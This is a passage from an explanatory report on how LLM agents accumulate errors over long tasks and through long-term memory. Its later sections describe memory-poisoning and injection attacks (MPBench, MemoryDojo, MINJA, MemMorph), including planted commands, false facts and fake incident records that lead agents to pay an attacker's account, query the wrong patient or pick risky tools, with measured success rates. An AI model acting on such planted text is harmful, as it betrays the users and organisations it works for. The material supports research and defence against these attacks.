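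In *AutoVend* (2026), a newer and harder test, one agent manages 20 vending machines that share a warehouse. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock. A low score could mean that an agent planned badly from the start or that it planned well and then lost track.

Overall scores often don't show whether pⁿ or the two-state model fits better. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. Their conclusion is a useful warning against judging an agent by its parts, but it is consistent with both models, since both are nonlinear. To choose between them, researchers need experiments that change one thing at a time, such as those with the rewritten histories or GPT-4o's final message.

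### Agents now finish much longer tasks

The length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly, which suggests that errors don't simply pile up, since agents would then struggle with any long task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length with a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by the time human experts need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.

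In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the fivefold rise between those two models. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short.

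Better recovery from mistakes seems to be part of the reason. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read the transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 runs by a newer one. The newer model was markedly better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had already failed. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, so it doesn't need to get every step right.

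In the two-state model, if the repair rate r is larger than the error rate e, the contaminated share never reaches one half, however long the run. An agent that makes many mistakes could therefore have an unlimited 50% horizon, provided it repairs them quickly enough and does nothing irreversible before then. For the state to be clean at least 80% of the time in very long runs, r has to be at least four times e. Kwa and colleagues also found the 80% standard harder to meet, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

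### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

The shape of the horizon curve might reveal something about repair. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes are the time a human would take. Each agent would then have a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is pⁿ with n counting human minutes instead of steps.

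If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them necessary, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He warned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of tasks.

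Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, λ sets the scale, and k describes how the hazard rate changes. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k < 1 and rises if k > 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans, and concludes that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

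The curve can't show that agents repair their errors, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a constant 1% risk. Among very short tasks, an extra minute reduces the average success rate by 5.5%. Among 50-minute tasks, the agent almost never completes the hard ones, so an extra minute reduces the average by only 1.1%. The hazard rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

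Zhao gets around the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the risk per minute is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once. If the risk falls as the agent goes on, the two-hour task is easier, and if the risk rises, it is harder. Zhao found no convincing sign in METR's data that the risk falls for any model. In the older of METR's two data releases, the risk seemed to rise for all five leading models. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed humans.

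If errors compound, the risk should rise. But it would also rise if the difficulty of tasks for agents grew faster than the time humans need to complete them, and METR's data can't separate these explanations. Zhao's method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody has checked. Zhao is the sole author of the preprint and credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics and text, so for now the paper is best read as a reason to doubt that the risk falls.

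The horizons are better established than any explanation of their shape. They show that agents now make fewer errors, repair more of them, or both, but not how much each change contributes. An agent whose state is clean half the time after 100 steps might make one error per 145 steps and repair none, or it might make one error per 50 steps and have about a 2% chance of repair at each step. The second agent would benefit much more from a tool that exposes its mistakes.

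### Errors that nothing reveals

An agent can repair an error only after something has revealed it. The repair rate is therefore a product of two probabilities:

r = d × f

Here d is the chance that something reveals the error at a given step, and f is the chance that the agent then fixes it. If the error makes a program crash, d is high. In the supplier example, d was close to zero because the payment tool reported success anyway.

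METR's software tasks probably make agents look better at noticing problems than they are. Ord notes that a computer could score all of the tasks in the original set automatically, and work of that kind often gives the agent feedback along the way. Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled where there were no clear feedback loops or where they had to look for relevant information. Agents repeatedly fail to notice problems in other studies too. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 trajectories from seven models and sorted the failures into three groups, two of which are failures to monitor the work and failures to judge its outcome.

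Some developers try to raise d by asking the agent how sure it is. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that acts on a doubtful belief writes the result into its history and treats it as fact in later steps. In the paper's method, the agent states its confidence and its reasons at every step, and both stay in its context. If its confidence falls below a threshold, usually set at 0.8 or higher, the agent reconsiders before it acts. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between an agent's final stated confidence and its actual success rate shrank from 0.31 to 0.17.

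That is an improvement, but the method responds to doubt, and an agent can be wrong without having any. An agent that reads the note "verified account 4471" in a later session would have good reason to state high confidence. To catch the error, it would need to check a source outside its context, such as the supplier's current website.

Silent errors come to dominate long runs even if they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent introduces an error in 2% of its steps. Nine out of ten errors are visible, and the agent has a 50% chance of repairing each of these at every step. The rest are silent and never get repaired. After 20 steps, about 3.5% of runs contain an unrepaired visible error and 3.9% contain a silent one. After 200 steps, the share with a visible error is still 3.5%, but the share with a silent error has grown to 33%. Better debugging would hardly change that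 33%, and if the agent saves silent errors to long-term memory, they keep accumulating across sessions.

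## How memory carries an error into later conversations

Once an agent saves a silent error to long-term memory, the error can affect conversations weeks later. An attacker can exploit this, but ordinary mistakes spread the same way. The agent saves a guess as a fact, and a summary drops its date, its source or any doubt about it. A search later returns the note because it resembles a new question. The agent then acts on the note and saves another that seems to confirm the first.

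### How a guess becomes a record

Many agents save lessons from past tasks, and a lesson is often a guess about why a task succeeded. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An agent switched on a lamp beside a pencil, but the game continued until it picked the pencil up. The only feedback ExpeL, a memory system that turns successful runs into general rules, had was that this run and others like it had succeeded. It wrote a rule that such tasks are complete once the lamp is on and the object is beside it or in the agent's hand. Later the agent had to look at a vase under a lamp, a task it had solved three times out of three without memory. This time it followed the rule and failed, because it declared the task finished after switching on the lamp beside the vase.

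A correct note can also mislead once it has lost its details. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2026) found that Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations, tended to keep the gist of what a user said and drop the specifics. When it updated an entry, it sometimes changed the date but not the content, which can make an old fact look new. Similarly, a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) reproduces a note, from a simulated science lab, that recommends using a lighter, another fire source or an oven to change a substance's state. This is good advice for boiling a substance but would also be applied to freezing, where heat is the wrong choice.

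Retrieval selects stored notes by their similarity to the new task, and agents tend to copy what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store past tasks with their outputs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one classifies attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following.

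Similar tasks often have similar answers, so some of this correlation would appear without any copying. A second experiment gives better evidence. The driving agent retrieved the same examples as before, but with the stored paths replaced by correct ones. It did better with the correct paths, and when it had been storing every run, the gap between the two conditions grew over time. The agent had copied a flawed path, stored the result, and later copied that result. The same loop occurred with the supplier payment, where the record of the first payment made the second look safe.

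A failure can begin at any of these stages. Deng and colleagues ran four memory systems on questions about long conversations and recorded every operation with its input and output text. For 160 wrong answers, annotators looked for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer if everything after it had worked properly. This is close to the removal test for chained failures, but the annotators reasoned about the effect of the correction and did not rerun the system.

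Faults occurred in extracting facts, updating entries, retrieving them and using them to answer. Mem0 failed in the most varied ways, partly because it also updates its entries. EverMemOS's failures often came from retrieval but rarely from extraction. All four systems sometimes gave a wrong answer even though the right memory was in the context. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often each system fails.

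Automatic diagnosis is still unreliable. GPT-5.4 identified the faulty operation in 46% of cases when it could search the records freely, 38% when it followed the recorded links between operations, and 19% when it read the log as one long text. Even so, three rounds of revising Mem0's prompts with the help of diagnosis raised the system's score on one set of questions from 59.1% to 66.7%, while revising them without it lowered the score to 44.7%.

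### Two routes from a wrong answer

A wrong answer can also affect later turns without entering memory. Suppose an assistant tells a user that her train leaves at 9:40 when it leaves at 8:40. Even if the assistant doesn't save the wrong time, the user may repeat the error by asking where to have breakfast near the station at nine.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, built an experiment to separate these two routes. Their causal graph has three variables for each turn: the user's question Q, the memory M that is available before the model answers, and the answer A. A wrong answer in turn t can reach the next answer in two ways:

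Memory route: Aₜ → Mₜ₊₁ → Aₜ₊₁

Question route: Aₜ → Qₜ₊₁ → Aₜ₊₁

The memory also carries over from turn to turn, so an error that enters by either route can last longer than one turn.

The researchers built 144 dialogues of fifteen turns, divided equally among six kinds of information: constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, personal details and routines. In turn 3, they replaced the model's answer with one of two versions that differed, as far as possible, in only one claim, which was right in one version and wrong in the other. They chose separately which version to give to the memory system and which to give to the simulated user who wrote the next question. This produced four runs of each dialogue, which then continued independently for twelve turns.

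Let Y be the share of dialogues in which the error appears at a given distance from turn 3. Its first subscript is the version that went to memory and its second is the version that went to the user, with c for correct and e for erroneous. The effects are

Total effect = Y(e,e) − Y(c,c)

Memory effect = Y(e,c) − Y(c,c)

Question effect = Y(c,e) − Y(c,c)

Subtracting Y(c,c) removes cases where the model would have made the same mistake anyway. If the two separate effects add up to more than the total effect, the routes overlap. The routes often overlapped, probably because one was already enough to produce the error.

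For Qwen2.5-7B, the error's total effect on the model's natural answers fell from 0.584 after one turn to 0.040 after twelve. For OLMo3-7B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, it fell from 0.642 to 0.067. The error lasted longer in memory and in answers to a direct question about the fact. After one turn, its effect on the direct answers was 0.944 for Qwen and 0.767 for OLMo. The probabilities that the models gave to the right and wrong answers also shifted towards the wrong one, which their ordinary replies did not always reveal. A user who no longer sees the error may therefore assume that it has gone, even though a question on the subject would bring it back.

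The memory route contributed more than the question route to these longer-lasting traces. The effect on the memory itself was 1.0 after one turn, but only because the researchers discarded dialogues in which the wrong claim didn't reach memory, or in which memory contained it even after the correct answer. That left 125 dialogues for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. The 1.0 therefore doesn't measure how often a memory system saves a mistake, although Qwen must have saved it in at least 125 of the 144 dialogues.

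How long an error lasted also depended on its subject. With Qwen, errors about preferences lasted longest, mainly through memory. With OLMo, errors about plans lasted longest, and they also affected what the user asked next.

Xiao and colleagues then tested repairs on Qwen, three turns after the error. Without a repair, the average effect on answers to direct questions over the following turns was 0.178. Restoring only the correct dialogue reduced the effect by 27.5%, to 0.129. Restoring only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, to 0.053, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%, to 0.003. Deleting a bad note in the middle of a conversation therefore doesn't fully remove the error's effect, because the wrong claim and the questions based on it remain in the dialogue.

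These repairs restored the state the dialogue would have had without the error. A deployed agent has no copy of that error-free state, so the results are closer to the best a repair could achieve than to what a user should expect.

Both models were small (7 billion parameters), and the researchers tested repairs on only one. A larger Qwen model played the user, wrote the pairs of answers and judged the results. When a different model judged them again, it found fewer errors, but the memory route still had the stronger effect. Simulated users are a bigger limitation, since a real person would probably object if an assistant got her preferences wrong. The dialogues also ran without a break. In a new session, the old dialogue would be gone, and the question route would work only if the user remembered and believed the error.

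### Rewritten summaries and separate entries

In most of these tests, a model rewrote the memory after every turn. Xiao and colleagues also tested a memory that stores each exchange as a separate entry and retrieves the three entries whose wording best matches the new question. The error gradually disappeared from the rewritten memory but remained in the separate entries. This comparison covers only what the memory contained. An old entry can affect an answer only if the program retrieves it, so separate entries may cause fewer wrong answers than the result suggests.

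Rewriting lets errors fade because each rewrite loses information, and it can lose correct information too. Zhang and colleagues tested this with puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which a solver has to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to turn into notes. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same 19 puzzles fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%. The repeated updates must therefore have caused the drop, since the solutions were the same. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that GPT-5.4 failed, but the body gives 54% as the share it still solved.)

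The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once without memory. After the first round of updates, it solved only 22 of them in any of its ten attempts. Some of that loss may be chance, because they had selected puzzles the model had already solved, sometimes by luck. But this selection can't explain why its average accuracy also fell from 55.1% after the first round to 38.5% after the tenth.

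Another test restricted what GPT-5.4 could do with its notes when new solutions arrived.

| What the model did with new solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing notes | 43.2% |
| Added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but didn't edit them | 64.0% |
| Added notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original solutions and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

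Reading old, imperfect notes while writing new ones seems to do more harm than rewriting existing notes, because one mistake can then influence many later entries. In Zhang and colleagues' results, banning rewriting added only 6.8 points, while hiding the old notes as well added another 20. Deleting notes also helped, perhaps because it removed some of the bad ones from view. The researchers instead conclude that rewriting does more damage than any other single step.

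A single note in memory can make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete. In a simulated online shop, one note told agents to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, without explaining what would make an item suitable. With this note in memory, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini completed 7 of 50 shopping tasks. Without the note, it completed 14 and turned the page less than half as often. Each figure comes from a single run, but GPT-5-mini also improved when the note was removed, from 18 tasks to 23.

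The decline also occurs in stronger models. Four of them had full control of their own notes in the coding agent OpenCode, including the ability to delete entries. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it still benefited. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, at 22%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below its starting score. Measuring from each model's highest score exaggerates the declines, because some peaks will be partly luck.

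Keeping the original records looks best in these experiments, but many of the records came with correct solutions. An agent at work also collects records of its own failures. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what agents should store, using GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
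|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial examples | 17 | 41 | 60 |
| Every run | 13 | 32 | 60 |
| Runs that a language model judged good | 31 | 37 | 61 |
| Runs that were correct or close to it | 39 | 51 | 63 |

Storing every run made two of the agents worse than storing nothing. The number of records doesn't explain the differences. The driving agent kept almost the same number under the last two rules but did much better with the accurate records. A poor judge can also do harm when deciding what to delete. When the researchers removed records that a language model considered unhelpful, the network agent's accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. When they used the correct answers to decide what to remove, it rose from 63% to 68%. The last row of the table also relies on correct answers, which an agent in an office rarely has.

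Rewriting memory removes good notes along with bad ones. Separate entries keep both, but because a wrong entry stays intact, somebody who later discovers the mistake can find and delete it.

### Does memory help on balance?

Developers add memory because it often helps. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks in ALFWorld without memory and 90% with the original records of past runs in its context. Lessons drawn from those records can help more than the records themselves. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 68% of tasks without memory, 66% with all the records and 74% with a set of lessons.

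An average score can hide tasks that an agent solved without memory but fails with it. Lee and colleagues, who propose linking each lesson to the run it came from, therefore measured gains and regressions separately. They ran an agent three times on each task without memory and took the majority result as its normal performance. The gain is the share of normally failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, and the regression is the share of normally solved tasks that it fails with memory.

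Their results for five benchmarks add up to 172 tasks that the agent normally failed and 649 that it normally solved. The table shows how many of these had a different outcome in an average trial. ExpeL is the system behind the lamp rule, AWM turns successful runs into procedures, and ReasoningBank draws strategies from successes and failures. The last row shows results for a simpler memory that the researchers built from short lessons.

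| Memory system | Tasks gained, of 172 | Tasks lost, of 649 | Average score (79.5 without memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 61 | 53 | 81.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 66 | 53 | 81.7 |
| ExpeL | 62 | 64 | 80.3 |
| Short lessons only | 98 | 39 | 87.0 |

Memory did not cause all of these changes, because agents also vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks it normally solved. Regression with the three existing systems was about as high or higher, but their gains were 7 to 14 percentage points larger than those of the reruns. With the short lessons, regression fell to 6.5%, so a good memory can also make an agent more consistent.

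To estimate how often memory caused failures, the researchers looked at 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a note that the agent had followed. The note was wrong in 70 cases. In 41, the agent applied a sound note to a task it didn't fit. In one of these, a friend's message asked the agent to handle an order and a payment request. Because of a note about answering requests by text, the agent sent him an unrequested confirmation and failed the task. In the remaining 73 cases, the agent misused a sound note or overlooked a better one. The 52% is a rough estimate because the judging model relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what influenced the agent.

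Whether memory helps also depends on the task and the model. ReasoningBank raised the average score but lowered scores on four of the eight test sets. With a different model, GLM-5.3-flash, AWM lowered the average score over three test sets from 71.2 to 68.2.

On this evidence, memory usually helps, though the existing systems helped only a little. Lee and colleagues built each memory once and left it unchanged, so the losses they measured don't include errors that grow as an agent keeps updating its notes. The four models in OpenCode did keep updating their notes, and their scores later fell 10 to 22 points below their peaks.

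## How an attacker plants text that acts later

In the planted version of the supplier example, a stranger stole a payment without access to the purchasing agent or its memory. But the theft depended on several events in a row, and many published success rates cover only one or two of them.

### Five conditions

Planted text can do harm later only if the agent reads it, stores it, keeps it, retrieves it for a later task and acts on it. The chance of harm in any one later task is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

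P(harm) = P(read) × P(store | read) × P(keep | stored) × P(retrieve | kept) × P(act | retrieved)

Each factor after the first is the chance of one event, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing agent has a 60% chance of opening the stranger's page. It then has a 95% chance of saving the false account number, and the note has an 80% chance of staying in memory. When an invoice arrives, the memory search has a 40% chance of returning the note, and the agent has a 25% chance of using it for the payment. Multiplying these gives the attack a 4.6% chance of success. A researcher who gives the agent the page and then checks its memory would report a success rate of 95%, because that test measures only whether the agent saves the number.

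The 4.6% applies to a single task, but a stored note can affect every later task. If each of 20 later tasks carries an independent 10% risk (40% × 25%) while the note survives, the chance of at least one wrong payment is 40%. Tasks are rarely independent, since a search that returns the note for one invoice will probably return it for the next, so the true figure would lie between 4.6% and 40%.

Over the 20 tasks, halving the chance that the agent stores the number would reduce the risk from 40% to 20%. Halving the chance that it acts on a retrieved note would reduce the risk only to 29%, because the agent can retrieve the note again in later tasks and act on it then.

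### Ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways outside text enters an agent's memory. The agent may obey a command to save something. It may choose to save information because its standing instructions tell it to keep whatever seems relevant. The program may save a summary when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents turn a finished task into a skill, a written procedure that they follow when a similar task comes up.

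The researchers' benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 test cases with six kinds of planted text. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running gpt-oss-120b. After each task, they checked whether the agent had saved the attacker's message. They then opened a new session with a request on a related subject and checked whether the agent followed the message. The rate from the second check covers only cases in which the agent had saved the message, so multiplying the rates from the two checks gives the success rate of the whole attack. The products in the table are calculated from unrounded rates.

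| Planted text | OpenClaw: saved × followed | HERMES: saved × followed |
|---|---|---|
| A command to save something | 18% × 44% = 8.1% | 43% × 86% = 36.8% |
| A command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 68% × 14% = 9.4% | 76% × 93% = 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until a summary treats it as important | 45% × 11% = 5.1% | 85% × 70% = 59.5% |
| A false fact, with no command | 8% × 6% = 0.5% | 65% × 42% = 27.2% |
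| A false record of an earlier success | 32% × 12% = 3.7% | 73% × 35% = 26.0% |
| A task whose steps the agent saves as a skill | Not applicable | 58% × 62% = 36.0% |

OpenClaw saved conditional commands almost four times as often as direct ones. Attacks with conditional commands still succeeded only slightly more often overall, because OpenClaw was much more likely to follow a saved command if it was direct.

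The two agents run on the same model, so the large gap between them must come from the programs around the model. HERMES has broader instructions about what to save, and it puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw sees a saved entry only if it calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that an agent that writes and reads memory more freely is easier to poison, although two agents are a small sample for a general rule.

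The false fact is the closest match to the stranger's supplier page. OpenClaw rarely saved such facts, while HERMES saved about two-thirds of them. Dash and colleagues say skills carry a further risk because HERMES revises them over time and treats any step that ran without error as sound. MPBench doesn't measure this risk because it checks only one later session.

The benchmark also simplifies how the planted text reaches the agent. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers placed the text beside the user's request and labelled it as outside data, so the agent didn't have to fetch it. The results therefore give little evidence about whether an agent would come across such text.

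### From storage to action

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows planted text through a longer series of sessions. Each of its 155 trajectories is a series of tasks, with a separate session for each task. The tasks come from four domains: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one domain. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the remaining 31 also mix them but begin with a long history of ordinary conversations.

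The researchers add the attacker's text once, usually to a tool result in the first task, and change nothing after that. The attacker wants the agent to take one specific action, such as sending a certain email, recommending a certain hotel or transferring $10 to a certain account.

The ordinary attack success rate measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal in the same session that it reads the planted text. MemoryDojo adds two measures for later sessions, where the text can affect the agent only through memory. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal in at least one later session. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which it does so.

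The five memory systems store sessions in different ways:

- A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes.
- Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them.
- Letta has a searchable archive and a small core memory that goes into every context.
- Mem0 extracts separate facts.
- Memora extracts facts too, but links each one to a record of the original session.

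Yang and colleagues first tested plain planted text. They then had another model revise the text for each memory system, using practice tasks from outside the benchmark. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the single-domain trajectories. All columns except the last are for the revised text.

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Share of those in which the agent acted on it | Behavioural reach | Task-level reach | Task-level reach, plain text |
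|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 71% | 44.0% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 30% | 9.3% | 7.8% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 51% | 46.3% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 40% | 21.0% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 67% | 29.8% | 20.4% |

In the paper, revising the planted text increased attack success, measured as task-level reach, by amounts ranging from 1.6 percentage points with Graphiti to 31 with Letta. The rate with Letta tripled, mainly because the agent became much more likely to act on the text once it had retrieved it.

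Four of the systems stored the text in more than 95% of runs, but their task-level reach ranged from 9% to 46%. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns only short statements about relations. In one inspected banking run, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search did not return it. Memora's links can have the opposite effect, because a search that finds a harmless fact may also return the session it came from, including the planted text.

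The gap was widest when GPT-5.4-mini used Graphiti. Graphiti stored the text in every run and retrieved it in 38% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 0.28% of them, about two of 709. The same model obeyed the text in half of the runs when it first read it, and with Memora it carried out the attacker's goal in 49% of later tasks. The researchers had revised the text for GPT-5.6-Luna, so text written for GPT-5.4-mini might have worked better with Graphiti.

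Some of the gap between storage and action comes from how Yang and colleagues count. They count reworded versions and fragments of the planted text as stored or retrieved, but a fragment may not contain enough of the instruction for the agent to carry it out.

Behavioural reach and task-level reach can rank memory systems differently. The plain text affected 25% of runs with Graphiti and 17% with Letta, but the share of tasks it affected was about twice as high with Letta. With the revised text, affected runs had an average of seven affected tasks with Letta and just over two with Graphiti. This is because an instruction that gets into Letta's core memory is in the context for every later task.

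The agent's first response also poorly predicts its later ones. With the revised text, GPT-5.6-Luna obeyed the instruction immediately in 19% of the A-MEM runs, but obeyed it in some later session in 71%. So in at least half of the runs, it ignored the instruction on first reading and later followed it from memory.

### How planted text makes copies

MemoryDojo distinguishes two ways that planted text can last. In persistence, a search returns an entry that the memory system wrote or changed in the session where the agent read the text. In propagation, the search returns an entry from a later session. For example, an agent retrieves an instruction to send a certain email and sends it. The memory system then records the email as part of that day's work, and a later search may return this record as well as the original entry.

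MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the sessions it saves, so the memory system can't simply store the same text again. New copies of the attacker's instruction come from what happened in the session, or from the memory system rewriting a harmless entry to include the instruction.

With the plain text, 18% to 40% of the retrievals involved a copy, depending on the memory system, compared with 37% to 63% with the revised text. The copy usually appeared together with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction make it look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but obedience also increases the number of copies, because an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of having obeyed. An experiment that deleted the copies and kept the original could separate the two effects.

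### Competition from genuine memories

A memory search returns a limited number of entries, so planted text competes with everything else the agent has saved. In the 31 trajectories with a long history, the memory held about 48 ordinary conversations before the agent read the planted text. Storage rates hardly changed, but the memory systems retrieved the text less often, and task-level reach fell for all five. It fell from 14.3% to zero for Letta, but only from 8.4% to 5.3% for Memora, and 45% of Memora's runs still contained at least one affected task.

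The attack also works more often when the user's task is in the attacker's chosen domain. In the mixed trajectories without a history, A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 82% of tasks from that domain and 66% of other tasks. When the text was retrieved, the agent acted on it 27% of the time in the chosen domain and 5% of the time in other tasks. An instruction to transfer money probably seems out of place when the user wants to rent a car.

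Competition is also the main issue in a dispute about an earlier attack, MINJA. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Older attacks such as AgentPoison (2024) required direct access to the agent's memory, but in MINJA the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory.

In one test, the attacker asks a hospital agent about patient A and claims that A's data is now stored under patient B's number. The agent looks up B and saves the exchange as an example for future questions. When someone else asks about A, the search returns the saved example, and the agent copies its reasoning and looks up B again. The attacker has deliberately triggered the experience-following described in the previous section.

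MINJA got the agent to produce the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the wrong result. Both figures are averages over six combinations of agent, model and dataset. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for a shopping agent. The first rate is very high partly because the hospital agent and a question-answering agent were designed to save every exchange.

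TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports the rates as over 95% and over 70%, which is roughly right. But it attributes them to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the main tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models named in the article come from a later study that challenges MINJA.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that the original tests made the attack too easy. They ran the attack on a health-record agent with an empty memory, and it succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When they gave the agent six genuine memories, two of them about the victim, the success rate dropped to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama.

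A genuine question about patient A resembles other genuine questions about A more closely than it resembles the attacker's questions, which also mention patient B, so the genuine examples rank higher. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the other users' queries were unrelated to the victim, so there were no genuine examples about the victim to outrank the planted records.

Ordinary records can compete with planted ones and weaken an attack, even when none of them are about the victim. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the success rate of attacks involving patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They think this is because questions about different patients are short and similarly worded. For the shopping agent, the success rate hardly changed, going from 98.9% to 97.8%.

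Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records, but that goes beyond their evidence. They tested one pair of patients and one question, and the attacker sent only two queries before the test, compared with 15 for most victims in the original study. Doubling the queries to four made no significant difference, but they didn't try 15. Because a search ranks records by similarity, a million records about other subjects may also hinder the attack less than two about the same patient.

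When Sunil and colleagues increased the number of entries a search returns from three to ten, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and from zero to 27% for Llama. They think builders are unlikely to retrieve that many, because it takes time and fills the context, but Mem0 returned up to 20 entries in the MemoryDojo tests.

The two studies are compatible if MINJA's rates apply to subjects about which the memory holds little else. A newly admitted patient would then be easier to target than one staff ask about every day. The attack also depends on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker would first have to take over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

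### Memories that change the choice of tool

In MINJA, the hospital agent uses the right tool on the wrong patient. Planted memories can also lead an agent to choose the wrong tool. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with both a safe tool and a risky one available. For example, an agent dealing with a faulty server could inspect the logs or shut the server down at once. The planted memories were written as technical facts, incident reports and company policies, and did not directly order the agent to use the risky tool.

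The researchers put three such records into a memory that held 300 genuine ones and tested ten models on three sets of tasks. At least one planted record appeared in the search results for more than 90% of tasks. The agent chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, with the highest rate for Claude Opus 4.1.

The main results include no test with a clean memory, so they don't show how many of these choices the agents would have made anyway. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the risky tool 25.8% of the time under a weaker attack on the same tasks. The rate with no attack is probably no higher, so the planted records would still account for most of the 85.9%.

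In one test, attacks that planted three records of different kinds succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for three records of the same kind. A statistic, an incident report and a policy look like independent support for the same decision, even if one person wrote all three.

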